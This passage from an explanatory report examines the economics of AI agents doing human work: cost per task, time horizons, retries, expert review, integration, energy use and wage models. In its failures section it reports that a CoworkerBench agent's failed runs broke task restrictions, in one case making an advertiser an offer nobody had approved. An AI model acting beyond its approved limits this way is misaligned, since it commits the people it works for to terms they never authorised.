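| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

For GPT-5, extending the horizon from 45 minutes to 2 hours raises the budget from about $10 to $240. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expected practical use to fall further behind METR's trend. He also warned that the sample was small and that the true costs might be several times lower, because METR had estimated prices for some OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive earlier model.

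A higher cost per task isn't enough to support his conclusion. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more computing because they now do work that would take a person longer. If an agent's cost rises from $4 for a task that takes a person one hour to $32 for one that takes eight, its cost per hour of human work is still $4.

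A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of each model's successful runs on tasks close to its time horizon with the human cost of the same tasks. For current leading models, the runs cost about 3 percent as much as human work, a human-to-AI ratio of roughly 33, and this percentage had not risen as time horizons grew. Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't cost a larger share of human pay either, though this may be because models succeed only on the cheaper long tasks.

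The reply then set a spending cap and found the longest task that each model had at least an even chance of completing within it. This length doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human cost ($3.75 per hour of human work, at an engineer's rate of $120 an hour). Tighter caps shortened the tasks and ruled out some models, but barely slowed the growth in task length.

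Both analyses divide a cost by task length, but Ord uses the maximum budget allowed for any task, while the reply uses the actual cost of successful runs. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. The larger budget extended the horizon partly by letting the model finish tasks of four hours or more. Ord's method therefore in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. By the reply's estimate, this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

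The reply's measure is closer to what a firm pays for a typical success, but the firm also pays for failures. If half the runs fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6 percent of human pay instead of 3. A failing run that continues until it reaches the limit costs more, so Ord's budget matters to a firm that can't tell early which runs will fail. In the reply's analysis, including failures raised the costs of some reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend.

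Later evidence from METR supports Ord's point that extra spending brings diminishing returns, on at least one kind of work. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR compared this with six agent runs to estimate the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than agents. The estimates ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

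The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1 and 1.5 percent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would improve it by about 4 percent. But the contest had already produced 78 records, so easy improvements were scarce, and the study didn't include newer models such as Opus 5.

### How failures multiply the cost

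For long tasks, an agent's reliability can matter more than its price. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple rule fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with every h hours of task length, where h is the 50 percent time horizon:

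success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50 percent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 25 percent chance of completing a four-hour one. If it starts again after each failure and every attempt has the same chance, the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the success rate:

attempts per success = 2^(t/h)

With h = 2, a two-hour task takes 2 attempts per success and an eight-hour task takes 16. Each attempt at the eight-hour task also involves four times as much work, so the cost per success rises 32-fold while a person's pay rises fourfold.

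If one attempt costs a fraction c of the person's pay and the agent's time horizon is h, the agent is cheaper for tasks shorter than h × log₂(1/c). At c = 0.03 and h = 2 hours, the limit is about 10 hours. Halving the price of an attempt adds only two hours to the limit, while doubling the time horizon doubles it to about 20. If someone also checks every attempt at a cost of 10 percent of the person's pay, the limit falls from 10 hours to about 6.

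Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, applied the same rule to an agent with a five-hour horizon and a worker who costs $150 an hour. The agent cost half as much as the person on an eight-hour task, 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and 40 times as much on a 40-hour task. These results assume the agent restarts the whole task whenever it fails. Checking during the task greatly reduces the cost, as the table shows for an eight-hour task and a two-hour horizon. The last column assumes each hour of agent work costs 3 percent of a person's hourly pay and leaves out the cost of the checks.

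| How the agent works | Expected agent work, in human hours | Cost as a share of human pay |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end, restarting after a failure | 128 | 48% |
| Tests catch each error immediately, and the agent restarts | 43 | 16% |
| Four two-hour stages, each repeated until it passes | 16 | 6% |

The middle row uses (h/ln 2) × (2^(t/h) − 1), the expected work when an attempt ends at its first error. In the last row, checkpoints save the completed stages, so a late mistake wastes at most two hours of work. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts would reduce its cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. The saving is limited because handovers take time and lose context, and some tasks don't divide cleanly. A failed attempt can have some value if finishing it takes a person less time than starting again.

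The rule may be too pessimistic about long tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the failure rate probably falls as an agent progresses. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton that raises t/h in the formula to a power of about 0.6. For an eight-hour task and a two-hour horizon, this reduces the expected attempts from 16 to about 5.

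But success rates by task length can't establish that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate stays constant or rises during each task. If that is the explanation, five attempts is too low an average, because the agent passes the easy tasks quickly and may never pass the hardest ones. Zhao also found that asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate on the steps shared by the short and long versions, which is another reason to divide long tasks.

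Repeated runs suggest that the chance of success differs a lot between tasks. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent solved 68.2 percent of tasks on a single run. If every task had the same chance of success, the agent would solve about 97 percent of them at least once in three runs and 32 percent all three times. For the 94 tasks with three scored runs, the actual figures were 84 and 50 percent. Retries therefore add fewer successes than the equal-chance assumption predicts, as Huang also found. Across Huang's three sets of tests, allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the cost per completed task by 24 to 90 percent.

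A failed attempt can also do damage that a retry doesn't undo. The *CoworkerBench* agent solved 32 of the 94 tasks on some runs but not others, and in half of these 32, a failed run broke one of the task's restrictions. In one, the agent made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

### What expert review does to the saving

Comparisons that leave out the cost of checking AI's work make it look very cheap. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost with and without expert review for 220 office tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86.

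In the version with review, an expert checks one attempt and redoes the task if the model's work isn't good enough:

expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − win rate) × human cost

The win rate, or how often graders preferred the model's work to the expert's, was 39 percent for GPT-5. The model cost about $0.76 per task, so the total is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The table gives the human cost or time divided by that of the AI-assisted route.

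| Model | Win rate | Cost ratio, no review | Cost ratio, review and redoing | Speed ratio, no review | Speed ratio, review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 90 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o has the best ratios without review and the worst with it. Tripling GPT-5's price would add about $1.50 to the $307, so ending a subsidy would hardly affect this comparison. If the expert kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one was good enough, the cost ratio would rise to 1.63. That assumes each new version has the same chance of success, although Patwardhan and colleagues expect the chance to improve as the expert adjusts the instructions.

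These are 2025 models, and newer ones do better. At GLM 5.2's success rate of 58 percent, the same formula gives a cost ratio of about 1.5. Even if a model succeeded every time, the ratio would be only 4.2 unless review became cheaper.

Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports a rule of thumb from Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy, that follows from the same arithmetic. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, the agent can start to create value once it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. In GDPval, review takes 27 percent as long as the task, so a model must win more than 27 percent of the time to save time. GPT-4o's win rate is well below that, so using it wastes time, while o4-mini's is just above the threshold, so using it saves a little.

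Requiring a win is a strict standard. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29 percent of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. If only the work with those ratings needed redoing, the cost ratio would rise from 1.18 to about 2.4.

About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. That corresponds to nearly 2 percent of all GPT-5's work. A firm that skipped review would save about $360 a task, but would lose all of that if catastrophic errors cost $20,000 each on average. Patwardhan and colleagues count neither these losses nor the time firms spend reviewing human work. The second omission makes their comparison less favourable to AI.

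The human costs include only wages, about $54 an hour. Stakenborg assumes that a skilled worker costs $100 to $200 an hour once overheads such as benefits, recruitment and office space are included. At $150 an hour, GPT-5's cost ratio without review would rise from 474 to about 1,300. With review it would stay at about 1.18, because the employer pays the same overheads for the person who checks and redoes the work. The saving per task would still grow from about $54 to $150, although some overheads, such as office space, don't fall when a firm moves one task to AI.

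### Cheaper models and larger bills

Some companies now spend more on AI than on the people who use it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios in April 2026 that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". The same article reports that Uber's chief technology officer had already spent the company's full AI budget for 2026. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes individual users with bills of more than $150,000 a month.

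Catanzaro's team is unusual because it does advanced research on AI models, so its computing costs were always likely to exceed its payroll, as om.co's *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) points out. Much of that spending may also have little to do with replacing labour. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and a human researcher would need computing for experiments too. Uber spent more than it had forecast, but that doesn't show that the work cost more than paying engineers to do it would have.

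A company's AI bill is the price per token multiplied by the tokens used per task and the number of tasks. At Uber, the halved token price and the 450 percent rise in token use would make the bill 2.75 times as large. The cost per task may have fallen if the extra tokens went on more tasks, or risen if they went on longer runs or repeated failures. Some of the use may not have been worthwhile, since companies have encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee made a leaderboard of the heaviest users.

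McKinsey's experts see the same pattern across companies. According to Estrada, Hämäläinen says that a given level of AI ability has become much cheaper since 2023, when GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. But he adds that agents now do far more work and AI vendors keep some of the savings as profit. One run of a task can cost up to 30 times more than another run of the same task. He recommends tracking the cost of each task, how often the agent succeeds and how long people spend checking its work.

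The price per token can't replace those measures. In *InfraBench* (2026), running 12 infrastructure tasks three times each cost between $0.82 and $193.93 depending on the model, and the most expensive models were not the most reliable. Grok 4.5 passed 31 of its 36 attempts for $15.47, or about $0.50 per pass. Fable 5 passed 33 for $57.82, or about $1.75 per pass. Each of Fable 5's two additional passes therefore cost about $21, which is worth paying if a failure takes an engineer an hour to fix, but not if it takes five minutes.

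## What the costs imply for forecasts of job replacement

A firm that pays people to do a task saves money by switching to AI only if

C + I/n + L < w × h

C is the cost per accepted task, including checks and repairs. I is the cost of integration, the engineering that connects an AI system to the firm's data, software and procedures. n is the number of tasks the system will do before the firm replaces it, and L is the average loss per task from errors that the checks miss. On the right, w is the cost of an hour of the worker's time, and h is the number of hours the firm no longer has to pay for or can put to other use.

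On GDPval's office tasks, GPT-5 with expert review cost about $307 a task, compared with $361 for an expert working alone. That leaves $54 a task to cover integration and missed errors. If missed errors cost nothing, a firm that spent $100,000 on integration would need about 1,850 tasks to recover it. However, about 1.8 percent of GPT-5's work contained catastrophic errors. If reviewers missed a tenth of these and each cost $20,000, the average loss would be $36 a task. That would leave $18 a task to cover integration, and the firm would need about 5,600 tasks.

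It is easy to overestimate h. If AI saves ten employees half an hour a day each, it frees five hours of working time a day, but the firm still employs ten people. The firm benefits only if they do something useful with the extra time, or if it later hires fewer people.

Energy hardly affects this condition, because electricity is such a small part of the price of AI work. A human-to-AI energy ratio of 44, or even 31,000, is therefore very weak evidence that a firm will switch to AI.

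Uctug and Adsal, in *AI vs. Human Labor*, nevertheless infer from energy costs that AI could soon replace workers much faster. They compare an hour's wage with the cost of the AI's electricity and carbon emissions for the same hour. For a self-driving vehicle in the United States, they count 17 cents for electricity and 31 cents for carbon, so replacing a driver paid $7.25 an hour appears to save $6.78 an hour. For farm machinery and security cameras, they set the AI's energy use to zero, so the saving equals the entire wage. The formula leaves out the cost of the vehicle, the cameras, the engineers and any accidents. It would have given much the same saving twenty years ago, when no company could sell a car that drove itself through traffic.

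### Checking ingredients at a bakery

Computer vision, software that interprets images, is a well-studied example of a technology that could do far more work than firms could profitably give it. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The researchers assume that engineers would charge $1,765,000 to build a typical system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. By their formula, the computing for the bakery's checks would cost only about $240 a year.

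AI would look 60 times cheaper than the bakers' wages if only computing were counted. Once engineering costs are included, a firm would need about 220 bakers to break even on wages over a system's expected five-year life. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the minimum viable scale. They also consider a bare-bones system with free data and computing and a small engineering team, for which a firm would still need about 55 bakers to break even.

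They applied the same reasoning to 414 visual tasks across US businesses outside farming. Thirty-six percent of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8 percent included one that the employer could profitably automate. Measured by pay, firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the visual work. Most firms were too small, and even one with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If every system had only bare-bones costs, the overall share would rise from 23 to 49 percent. If one system for each task could serve the whole economy, the share would be 88 percent.

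Automation would spread gradually even as costs fall. If the cost of a system halved every year, firms could profitably automate half of the visual work by 2026, but some of it would still be cheaper for people to do in 2042. If the cost fell by 10 percent a year, firms could still profitably automate less than half of the work in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the research, describes a disruptive first wave of tasks that are already profitable to automate, then a slower spread that depends on cheaper systems or new business models.

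In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, no longer assume that a system must match the worker it replaces. Instead, each firm in their model chooses how accurate a system to buy. The cost of accuracy rises steeply near perfection, so it is often cheapest to buy a moderately accurate system and have a person handle what it can't. They find that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The earlier estimate was 23 percent, but the two studies model costs and labour savings differently, so the difference doesn't show a decline over time. In both studies, much more automation is profitable when many firms share a system.

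A firm that rents a general-purpose language model shares the cost of developing it with millions of other customers, so it is closer to the bare-bones case than to the $1.8 million project. But someone still has to connect the model to the firm's records and test it on the firm's own cases, and a fall in token prices doesn't by itself make that work cheaper.

### What a gigawatt could do

Even if AI became profitable for most office work, a shortage of electricity might slow the switch. GLM 5.2 used 0.12 kWh per task in the *Joules-to-GDP* tests and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, supplies 24 million kWh in a day:

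24,000,000 kWh / 0.12 kWh = 200 million tasks

200 million × 1.64 hours / 8 hours = 41 million eight-hour days

The 1.64 hours already includes failed tasks as zero savings but leaves out other costs. The table adds these one at a time, using Garland and Heneghan's 31 percent allowance for spare capacity and networking.

| What the calculation includes | Eight-hour days saved per gigawatt-day |
|---|---|
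| Metered energy only | 41 million |
| Cooling and other power losses | 29 million |
| Spare capacity and networking | 22 million |
| 20 minutes of expert review per task | 18 million |
| Experts who already use AI | 3.2 million |

The last row is so low because AI saves 65 percent less time when the expert already uses a chatbot, while the review takes just as long.

The United States has roughly 160 million workers. Saving eight hours of work for each of them would take about 4 gigawatts based on the first row and 50 based on the last. US data centres used an average of 20 gigawatts in 2023, and the whole country uses nearly 500. Electricity therefore wouldn't rule out widespread substitution, but building that much supply could delay it.

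These totals assume that all work resembles GDPval's digital office tasks, which exclude most of what a nurse or a plumber does. They also leave out training and experiments. If energy use is proportional to spending, developing new models could add between 0.6 and 2.8 kWh for every kWh used to run existing ones. Demand is another limit, since customers may not want 41 million days' worth of extra reports and spreadsheets every day, although lower prices would lead them to order more.

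### Working back from tokens

A forecaster can also estimate how much electricity AI would need for a given amount of work by multiplying the days of work, the tokens AI uses per day of work, and the energy per token. The next table shows the electricity AI would need to do the work of one billion people for 250 days a year, at 60 Wh per million tokens, which is about the rate in Couch's and Hausfather's logs. The last column compares the result with world electricity use of about 32,000 TWh a year.

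| Tokens per day of work | Electricity per day of work | Electricity per year | Share of world use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.06 kWh | 15 TWh | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 0.6 kWh | 150 TWh | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 6 kWh | 1,500 TWh | 5% |
| 1 billion | 60 kWh | 15,000 TWh | 47% |

GLM 5.2's metered energy comes to 0.59 kWh for eight hours of expert work, close to the second row.

Estimating energy from prices gives a much higher figure. Suppose customers pay $1 per million tokens, the provider spends 60 cents of that on running the model, and 12 percent of that spending goes to electricity at 6 cents per kWh. A million tokens would then use 1.2 kWh, twenty times the rate in the table, and the second row would rise to 3,000 TWh, or 9 percent of world use. The least reliable part of this estimate is electricity's share of the price, which is about 7 percent under these assumptions. For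 GLM 5.2, the share was about half a percent at the same electricity price, so this method would have overestimated the model's energy use about 14-fold.

The number of tokens per day of useful work is even less certain. Hausfather's agents used about 80 million tokens per working day. That usage belongs near the third row if it replaced one day of one person's work, and near the second row if it replaced ten days.

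Token use can rise quickly with the length of a task. Agents reread their earlier text at each step, so a run with eight times as many steps rereads about 64 times as much text if each step adds the same amount. Dividing the job into eight separate runs avoids most of the extra rereading, but some jobs can't be divided. Firms will probably start by automating the work that is easiest to divide and check, so average token use per task could rise as AI spreads to harder jobs, even if better models use fewer tokens for each existing task.

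Chips may run short before electricity does. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Working around the clock at a person's pace, the agents on leading models would do as much work as about 100 to 510 million people working eight-hour days, compared with more than three billion workers worldwide.

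### Wages when AI can do most work

The adoption condition treats the worker's wage as fixed, but widespread automation would change wages. Economists disagree about how far wages could fall, and the answer depends partly on which resources stay scarce.

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen if AI could do every kind of work with enough computing, and computing kept growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and a person's pay is limited to:

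highest wage = price of computing × computing needed to replace the person's work

The cost of replacing a worker with AI is what the computing could earn in its next best use, and this cost limits the worker's wage. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing that could earn $40 elsewhere, no employer would pay the accountant more than $40 for that hour. People who do the supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than this limit, because otherwise AI would take over that work too. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing grows, because the number of people does not grow with it.

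Restrepo still expects total wages to be higher than in an economy without AI. He reasons that workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone must compete with AI for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that he starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and full automation might leave them worse off.

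Thompson and colleagues also think a high cost per task could delay full automation for a long time. They cite the computer vision study as evidence that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. The study supports this only for some visual tasks.

The economics writer Noah Smith is more optimistic about jobs. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases its argument on comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least other output. In Smith's example, a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Suppose the human doctor could produce only $20 an hour as an engineer.

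| Who does what | AI's output | Doctor's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, doctor does the engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| AI does the engineering, doctor sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as productive as the doctor at medicine, but the doctor should still treat the patient because the AI's computing power is worth more in engineering.

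The doctor's pay depends on how scarce computing is. A fifth of a unit of computing could do the doctor's work. When a unit earns $2,000 in engineering, that fifth costs $400, so the doctor is cheaper at $200. If computing became so plentiful that a unit earned only $500 elsewhere, replacing the doctor would cost $100, so the doctor could charge no more than that. At $20 a unit, the limit would be $4. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine in all three cases.

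Smith doubts that computing would become so cheap relative to its uses. He argues that the more AI produces, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's most valuable uses. But he says his argument requires AI to be limited by something people don't need in order to work, such as chips. If the limit were energy, which people also need, owners of AI could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food or fuel. In his 2026 repost of the article, Smith therefore supports laws that would stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

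Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that comparative advantage determines who does which work, not whether the pay is enough to live on. He uses a standard model of production:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Suppose output is Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI that can replace people), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents are invented for illustration. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If AI multiplies labour by 100 and capital also grows 100-fold, but land and technology stay fixed, wages fall by 37 percent. Technology would have to improve by about 58 percent to cancel that fall. If capital grows only tenfold, wages fall by 68 percent.

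Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, but not once technology approaches its physical limits. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. A collapse in wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments.

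In the long run Barnett describes, AI's energy needs replace a person's subsistence needs as the floor on wages, so the energy comparison matters much more than it does to a firm today. GLM 5.2 uses about 0.8 kWh of electricity for eight hours of expert work, including cooling and other power losses, and generating that electricity takes about 2 kWh of fuel. A person's body needs about 2.4 kWh of food a day, and producing and delivering that food takes about 12 times as much energy. On these tasks, AI therefore uses less energy than it takes to feed a person, not counting training and equipment. But it still costs $1.17 an hour ($1.92 for 1.64 hours), mostly for equipment.

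| Argument | Resource costs it depends on |
|---|---|
| Restrepo | The computing needed to replace each kind of work, and what that computing could earn elsewhere |
| Smith | Whether chips stay scarce for reasons other than energy and land |
| Barnett | The energy and land AI needs, compared with what a person needs to live |

### What forecasts should report

A useful forecast would give the AI's success rate on the work, the time people spend checking it, the price trend at a fixed quality, and how much work the available computing could support. A falling price can be misleading without the success rate and checking time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, far faster than the halving in Svanberg and colleagues' fastest case. The table applies GDPval's formula, which accounts for reviewing the AI's work and redoing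 its failures, to GLM 5.2, which has a 58 percent success rate, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected cost per task | Human-to-AI cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $240 | 1.5 |
| Price falls 13-fold | $238 | 1.5 |
| Checking takes half as long | $197 | 1.8 |
| Half as many failures | $164 | 2.2 |
| Half the checking time and half the failures | $121 | 3.0 |

A lower price would matter more if the firm used the savings for extra attempts or automated tests that raised the success rate.

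In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually when a shortage of computing limits automation. When AI's abilities are the limit instead, firms can switch to AI as soon as it is good enough, and pay can drop suddenly. A steady price trend would then give workers little warning.

Ability still seems to be the limit for much skilled work, since no model that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for employees. Even so, customers are buying far more AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.5 times its revenue in all of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But sales figures don't separate work that employees used to do from experiments and additional output.

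The employment studies that Svanberg and colleagues discuss predate AI agents. In one, US workplaces whose tasks AI could do reduced their hiring for non-AI jobs after 2010, but the researchers found no such effect across whole occupations or industries. Svanberg and colleagues' own measures explained about 11 percent of the variation in unemployment risk from 2010 to 2020, at least as much as any earlier measure they tested.

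Even an accurate forecast of lost tasks would not give the number of people out of work. Between 2017 and 2019, about 11 percent of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year, yet total employment grew because employers created more jobs than were lost.
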